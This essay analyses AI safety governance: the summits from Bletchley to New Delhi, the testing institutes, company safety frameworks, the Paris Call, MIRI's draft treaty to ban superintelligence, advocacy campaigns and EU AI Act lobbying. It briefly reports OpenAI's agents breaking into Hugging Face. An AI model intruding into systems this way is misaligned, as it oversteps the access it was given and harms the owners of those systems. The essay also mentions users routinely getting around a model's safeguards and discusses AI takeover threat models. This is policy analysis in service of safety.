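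The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which committed them to very little. Signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and accepted that national approaches might differ. A smaller group discussed who would test the models on the second day. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, called the result limited but meaningful progress and said there were few details about the promised early access to models.

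Companies made greater commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including all the leading American developers, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu AI. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in early 2025.

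On paper this was the strictest promise of the series, because it included a condition for stopping. But each company chose its own thresholds and would judge for itself whether it had crossed them. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, for example for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), had placed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as aims of the summits.

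### Paris and New Delhi

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the companies' promises, but they did not include the shared thresholds that ministers had agreed to develop. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

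The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He criticised European regulation of technology companies and said that when a large incumbent calls for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Investors and open-model developers had made the same accusation of regulatory capture in 2023, and the government with the most power over frontier developers had now adopted it.

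The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and covered too little on national security. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats Britain's refusal as a prominent sign that it was turning away from safety. The refusal is weak evidence of that, because the text barely covered safety and a country disappointed by that omission could also have declined to sign.

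India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. It presented security and trust largely as ways to support adoption. The American delegation could accept this text while rejecting any global governance of AI.

| Summit | Endorsements | Treatment of severe risk | Main emphasis |
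|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Understanding frontier risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 nations for the ministerial statement; 16 companies for their own commitments | Thresholds for "severe risks" | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Reference to earlier safety work | Access, jobs and sustainability |
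| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Security and trust as supports for adoption | Development and wider use |

### Why the subject changed

New governments account for part of the change. Labour won the British election in July 2024, and by September AEI's *The UK’s AI Policy Pivot* (2024) had described a turn from leadership on safety to adoption at home. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. But the Seoul Declaration had put innovation alongside safety while Sunak and Joe Biden were still in power, so the shift began before either government changed.

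The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* stresses the industry's change of position. Altman told Congress that regulation was essential, then lobbied against a safety provision fifteen months later. This shows that OpenAI's support weakened once it faced a specific text, but not that companies caused governments to rewrite the summit declarations. Not all companies welcomed the result; Amodei, for example, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Industry influence is easier to see in what stayed the same, because governments never made the companies' promises binding and continued to depend on the companies for access.

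The sequence of texts best fits what each host wanted. A host chooses the title and agenda, and usually prepares the first draft. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety. France had a leading AI company, Mistral, and wanted data centres. India could speak for countries more worried about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it. But a host's priorities can change. In November 2026 Macron, who had presided over the investment summit, hosted a meeting whose declaration named loss of control. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, one of the signatories.

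### What the institutes can test

In November 2023 Sunak turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The companies had offered "early or priority access" without settling the practical terms, and British officials asked for model weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite demands from others. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request. According to TIME, they did not want to antagonise the companies and risk losing access.

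They still worried that a company might watch the tests and alter its model to pass. Under the compromise, companies would not log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and testers would not enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for instance, testers can ask it to design experiments with a harmless one. If the model gives expert help with the harmless virus, it can probably do the same with the dangerous one.

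By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its tests cover chemical, biological and cyber risks, and a model's ability to act without supervision and to manipulate users. Testers also try to defeat a model's safeguards. In joint tests of a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that users could routinely get around its safeguards.

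Passing these tests does not certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk. The institute often keeps its results private and does not disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. It also has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful developers. A planned bill, discussed in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, would have made the companies' voluntary commitments binding and given the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced the bill in Parliament by January 2025.

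The Biden administration founded an American AI Safety Institute at the same time as the British one, inside the government's standards agency and with about a tenth of the British institute's budget. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to their models before release. That access was also voluntary. Bills before Congress in 2026 would change the government's powers.

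### What the new names changed

In the week of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its testing institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said security had been the focus from the start, but Fortune (2025) noted that the institute had also looked at the manipulation of public opinion and at bias in AI used by transport and emergency services. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* interpreted the change as alignment with Washington.

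In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rachovitsa reports that the standards agency told scientists working with it to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. The United States also stayed out of the second and third joint tests organised by the international network of institutes, while Britain helped lead them. The head of South Korea's institute objected that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

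Rachovitsa concludes that both institutes now deal only with security, in the sense of protection against outside threats and malicious actors. This goes too far for Britain, whose institute continued to study loss of control and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the British and Canadian institutes to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work on "societal resilience". Safety advocates had liked the British institute's old name, but much of the research they wanted continued after it changed. The renaming mostly hurt work on bias and unequal treatment, which were concerns of the groups that had protested before Bletchley.

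### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul deadline for publishing safety frameworks was the Paris summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by METR, the testing nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, listed six signatories that had published none by about that time. Four were among the original 16 (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute), and two, 01.AI and Minimax, had joined later. Of the other original signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices. The remaining ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had frameworks of the promised kind.

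Publication is the easiest promise to verify, but a company can rewrite its framework afterward. Anthropic's October 2024 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework both allowed the company to relax safeguards if a rival moved ahead without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. That pledge had been the company's clearest equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. Exceptions for rivals' behavior make a voluntary commitment weakest under heavy competition, when safety advocates most want it to hold.

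### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and four civil-society supporters, including Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation LawZero. The list was still open, and the next day the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

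The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google and Meta had both signed the earlier Seoul commitments, so the Paris Call covered fewer of the leading developers.

The Paris Call was much closer in subject to Bletchley than to the previous Paris summit. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to share warnings of serious incidents. Governments offered confidential channels for whistleblowers. The testing institutes' international network would help make results comparable. Its members had earlier rejected an American and British proposal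 to rename it, but by now it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, without the word "safety".

Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. This covers more than released products, but the new text sets no condition under which a company must shut a model down, whereas at Seoul companies had promised to stop when they could not keep risks below their own thresholds. The new text's request that developers support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing arrangements, which leaves a company ample room to refuse an evaluator.

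The firmest passage commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A company therefore has nothing to comply with where a government has set or recognised no standards. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, did not sign.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair on enforcement, because the text contains no deadlines, penalties or common risk limits. Even on a body for sharing incident reports, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In May 2024, ministers in Seoul had promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Two and a half years later, the Paris signatories promised a common framework but set no date for it.

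## The campaign for a treaty or ban on superintelligence

The main weakness of voluntary promises like those of Seoul and Paris is that a company may drop them when a rival pulls ahead, and better drafting can't fix that. During 2025, part of the safety movement gave up on company promises and began to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, enforced by treaty.

### The case for prohibition

Much of the theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000. MIRI began with technical alignment research, but since mid-2023 it has turned towards policy and public persuasion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

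If governments continue to leave companies mostly alone, Barnett and Scher expect a high risk of both AI takeover and misuse. They think an American national project to build superintelligence first would keep the technology away from terrorists but carry high risks of takeover, war and permanent bad government. Rival states might instead slow each other down by threatening sabotage, which works only while each can monitor the other's projects. Barnett and Scher favour a fourth course, in which countries build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it. The risk ratings are the researchers' judgments. A government that doubts the extinction argument could still want an off switch in case it changes its mind.

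In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky (2026) argues that only a worldwide law would help. He says that stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, whereas stopping one coal plant does prevent a little warming. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if one company failed, others would buy its chips. Yudkowsky rejects violence against researchers and companies partly for the same reason, since it would frighten people and change nothing. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence built in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

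The case for a treaty or ban depends on the premise that any superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is smaller and varies with the developer's care has a reason to prefer some developers to others. Yudkowsky accepts the premise, so he has no such reason. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes him as saying that some Anthropic employees are noticeably better than the rest of the industry, but that the law should still treat all the companies alike.

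### The two appeals of 2025

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce the bans. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, and more than 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework under its old name, Zhipu AI. Connected by Data, which had helped organise the protest against the Bletchley summit's focus on remote risks, also signed.

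They could all sign because the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves that choice to scientists and diplomats. Its examples of possible red lines include AI control over nuclear launches, mass surveillance, chatbots that pass themselves off as human, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could easily accept a ban on impersonation, but a ban on superintelligence would end its main project. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement.

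The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and until the public firmly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. FLI reported over 15,000 by that evening, and the AI Safety Newsletter later put the total above 50,000.

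Hardin (2026) lists the early signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 extinction statement but did not sign this one, which called for a prohibition on what their companies were trying to build.

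FLI did not say who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would detect a violation, or who would judge when scientists and the public agreed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. MIRI's staff, by contrast, wrote their draft treaty to show what the prohibition would look like in practice, and it would halt frontier training, possibly for decades. Russell's reading could lead to a licensing agency, a much smaller demand than a halt.

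FLI published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In Hardin's summary, 73% wanted robust regulation, 64% thought that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of "unregulated development". A reader in the discussion of *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quoted another summary, which describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development". Few people are likely to endorse a policy under that description. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5% to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who wants regulated development, or has no opinion, as an opponent of the race. The 64% is better evidence of support for the statement. But neither summary mentions drawbacks such as slower medical progress or Chinese inspectors in American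 data centres, so it is hard to infer from the poll how many people would support an actual treaty.

### How the draft treaty would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's proposed treaty in 15 articles, while acknowledging that the political will for it does not exist. Parties would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so in practice the treaty would limit the number of calculations in a training run. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

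| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. A typical compute threshold for safety duties is 10^26 operations, a hundred times the upper limit. Companies could still run and sell their existing models, but they could not train better general ones.

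Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are, so every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total at 2025 prices) would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running efficiently need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years for 10^24, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could train small models but would struggle to reach the banned range.

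Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is easier because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and power meters, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

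The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, along with publishing, funding or teaching the prohibited parts. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it unavoidable, because the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 undeclared chips could train it in a week. Governments would also track and interview former AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have roughly 5,000 research staff, few enough to make this conceivable.

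The United States and China would run the system through an executive council on which each had a veto. A technical body under the council could tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days. A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and if the council approved it by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. For undeclared sites in those two countries, the draft relies heavily on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, to whom it promises asylum. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its challenge inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

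Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. An attacking member would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not take territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large computing clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked after leaving.

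Yudkowsky applies this to North Korea. He says that if it built a secret data centre, the great powers should warn it and then destroy the building with conventional missiles, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He argues for stating the threat bluntly, because Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 may have gone to war after misreading polite warnings. Blunt wording would help with a government that misunderstood the threat, but not with one that understood it and doubted that Washington would risk a nuclear war over a data centre.

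### Objections to the treaty

Hidden chips are the most obvious problem. MIRI estimates that inspectors would easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably find one with 10,000. Whether they would find one with 1,000 is unclear, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, yet the limit is 16. Scher and colleagues reply that sales records, electricity use and informants would together expose most clusters, and that a small one could achieve little. The second point holds only while the research ban works. Finding much better training methods takes few chips and no large building, and if a few people did so secretly, the clusters that inspectors had missed would become dangerous.

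The design is also weaker now than when it was drafted. It controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that more capable models would require inspectors to examine how people use them, which is harder and more invasive. Developers have since released far stronger models, so a treaty signed now would probably need those inspections.

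MIRI argues that China and the United States both have reason to agree to a treaty, because both would lose a race to superintelligence and gain from a halt they can verify. A pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But the two countries would give up different things under the treaty. The United States would lose its lead in AI models. China would be held to its current disadvantage in chips, because the draft bans research into better chipmaking and lets the United States veto China's imports of chipmaking machines. A Chinese government that believed in the danger might accept those terms, but one that was unsure could easily see the treaty as an American export control with added inspections.

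Other countries might object that two governments would control everyone's AI. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed, and ordinary members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues point out that on the present course, if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong argument against leaving the matter to companies, but it does not show that the alternative must be a council of two, and the draft does allow the council to grow. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of permanent bad government under a halt as medium.

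The treaty would also delay whatever good a more capable general AI might do, perhaps for decades, and hurt financial markets. MIRI argues that no benefit justifies even a 10% chance of extinction. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least that chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the researchers gave a lower figure. A fair comparison would also need to estimate how much the treaty would reduce the danger and how likely it would be to start a war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a halt as low, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that authorises air strikes on nuclear-armed states.

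### Parliament, the streets and the churches

ControlAI, a London group led by Andrea Miotti, takes the argument directly to legislators. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the group advertises to the public, sends unsolicited emails to politicians, and then briefs them. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign, which explicitly mentions extinction and superintelligence and asks for binding regulation. That is a high success rate for a message that many advocates considered too strange for politicians. But backing a campaign is much easier than voting for a law that the government and the industry oppose.

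PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international halt and organises volunteers and street protests in several countries. Its most concrete campaign of 2025, however, was about holding Google to its voluntary Seoul commitments. In June, members demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking those commitments by releasing the model Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. In August, the group published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians with the same complaint.

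FLI has also sought a wider range of allies. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar American advertising and lobbying campaign called Protect What's Human, and on 4 March it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles shared by unions, churches, populist conservatives and progressives. The name marks a shift in emphasis from extinction to the parts of human life that AI might damage, such as work, family and faith. Trippenbach and colleagues had found that people worry more about such subjects than about extinction.

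Some prohibitionists fear that alliances of this kind will make the demand for a ban less clear. Laws that don't restrict superintelligence might satisfy both a union worried about layoffs and a church worried about chatbot companions. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for instance, explained why he signed FLI's 2025 statement by complaining about AI that grooms children and sells advertisements. Alfour says the people who advised ControlAI to concentrate on current issues "were wrong."

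Some evidence supports Alfour. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the question under the heading *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* It quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who doubts that AI will cause extinction but thinks their proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Authors choose their own endorsements, so this shows only that frankness does not repel every official. MIRI also welcomes allies with other motives, and its draft treaty says that a halt would help against unemployment and misuse as well. Dilution is a greater danger when partners agree on general principles than when they sign the same prohibition for different reasons.

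### Prohibition or smaller steps

Many safety advocates share the fear of AI takeover but would rather work toward the disclosure rules, independent evaluators and incident reports that Arnold and Toner recommended. A contributor to the discussion of *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls debating the most ambitious rules at this stage "a bit of a luxury problem". The contributor argues that even the basic measures are missing, and that without them nobody would learn whether stricter ones are necessary.

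Prohibitionists reply that the warning may come too late. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and with each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Prohibitionists also doubt that AI can be relied on to do the alignment research. OpenAI had a team for this purpose but has since disbanded it, and the approach remains a focus at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be misaligned.

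In practice the two programmes overlap. MIRI's treaty has a staged version that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, then adds secure lines between officials, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. Incrementalists want much the same measures. Arms control usually developed in stages too. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty capped their size. The disagreement is mainly about what to ask for now. A modest law might lead to the training of inspectors that a later treaty needs, or it might let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

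Both programmes need politicians who care. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (Kuperman, 2026), a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that public opinion alone won't produce them. For example, most Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but the federal government did not ban chrysotile asbestos until 2024. Kuperman therefore wants safety advocates to elect their own people, starting with Dustin Moskovitz as president. One commenter objected that a 10% chance of persuading a likely winner is worth more than a 1% chance of electing an ally. Kuperman replied that the two efforts go together, because politicians will take notice only once votes are at stake.

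### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

The UN has created two bodies for AI, neither of which can restrict it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give every government the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each government a chance to speak. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to go further and develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, under independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

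The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies must be accountable too, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he again called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. For frontier models he asked for a "framework", which could mean anything from a treaty to another declaration. He did not propose banning superintelligence.

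The Barbados summit also exposed a conflict between the prohibitionists and the countries whose votes they would need at the UN. Participants supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, however, a Caribbean research centre would need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model.

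The American and Chinese governments have agreed on very little that would limit AI. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but this did not require either to give up anything it wanted to do. Scientists have gone further. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that favoured enforcement through national regulation and international cooperation. Several eminent Chinese scientists also signed the Global Call. Chinese officials have therefore probably heard the argument for a treaty from people they respect, but the scientists cannot commit their government to one.

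### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), which governments had not done. Two of the plaintiffs' main concerns, consumer protection and children's safety online, had little to do with superintelligence until recently.

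The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which broadly forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly and developing superintelligence at all, as Bot Mutiny reports in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Like the pause letter of 2023, the complaint uses the industry's own statements against it. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction".

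The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies harmed them specifically, because only those who have lost money or property can sue under the law. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, an argument that California's supreme court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. They must then persuade a state judge to halt one of the country's largest industries under a statute that does not mention AI. An early victory seems unlikely.

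If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, though, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath about what they believe the risks are. An injunction would achieve far more, but it would bind only these five developers. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, others would then buy the chips and continue the work, if not in California then in China.

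## The EU AI Act and the fight over general-purpose models

The European Union was already writing a binding AI law when ChatGPT appeared. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The hardest argument was over general-purpose models, which customers can use for many purposes and which the first draft did not cover.

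### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021. It sorted AI by what people do with it. A few uses, such as social scoring, would be illegal. "High-risk" uses, including hiring, education and border control, would be subject to heavy requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and sellers would have to show that they had met these requirements before putting a product on the market. Most other software would face few requirements or none. The scheme had no category for a model with no fixed purpose. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes, obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which show that the Commission had thought a definition of such models unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated".

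Suppose a ten-person Dutch company used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build software that ranks job applicants. Because hiring is a high-risk use, the company would be responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen, while OpenAI, which had chosen the data, would have no obligations.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had submitted comments on the draft by August 2021. In May 2022, its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* proposed wording for new articles that would require developers of general-purpose systems to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems. An outside body would also have to assess each system before it went on sale. FLI argued that the original developers, nearly all of them large American or Chinese companies, were better able than their customers to assess the systems, and that one flaw in a model would spread to every product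 built on it. The paper's examples are anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide, and it does not mention extinction.

This helped FLI find allies among groups that elsewhere regarded talk of AI takeover as a distraction. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that in October 2022 FLI published a letter in which ten organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems. The AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation made the same demand after ChatGPT's release. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, Mozilla's president cited Timnit Gebru's warning against hype as a reason to regulate the models. The two camps could work together in Brussels because the discussion was about who should carry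 a legal duty, and both wanted developers to carry it, though for different reasons.

### The industry campaign

Member state governments, which negotiate laws in the Council, took up the question first. In spring 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed that developers of general-purpose systems check their own compliance with a lighter version of the high-risk rules. Google told the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to the developers. In a July 2022 paper, Google argued that such systems were not high-risk in themselves and that some of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. Microsoft wrote that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, because a developer that does not know how customers will use a tool cannot assess the risk. The US government sent the Council a paper with much the same objections.

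Microsoft's point is partly right, because a developer cannot know whether a customer will use a model to write advertisements or to screen refugees. But a developer can test for dangers that don't depend on the customer, such as an ability to help build weapons, and a customer usually cannot. The high-risk rules were poorly suited to that kind of testing, which is one reason legislators eventually wrote separate rules for models.

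The companies also argued on behalf of small businesses. BSA, a trade association that Microsoft helped to create, circulated a letter warning that duties on general-purpose AI would hurt small developers and users. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because without those duties they would bear the cost of compliance. In December 2022 the Council postponed the matter and asked the Commission to work out suitable rules.

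OpenAI's part in this campaign became public in June 2023, when Perrigo (2023) published documents from the Commission's files in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Three OpenAI employees had told Commission officials at a meeting in June 2022 that they were worried the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September the company sent a seven-page paper stating, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." It opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. OpenAI supported its case for lighter treatment by describing its own safeguards, which it called "industry-leading".

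The Parliament's June 2023 text left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI had wanted. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME. Google, Microsoft and several governments had asked for similar things, so the documents do not show how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

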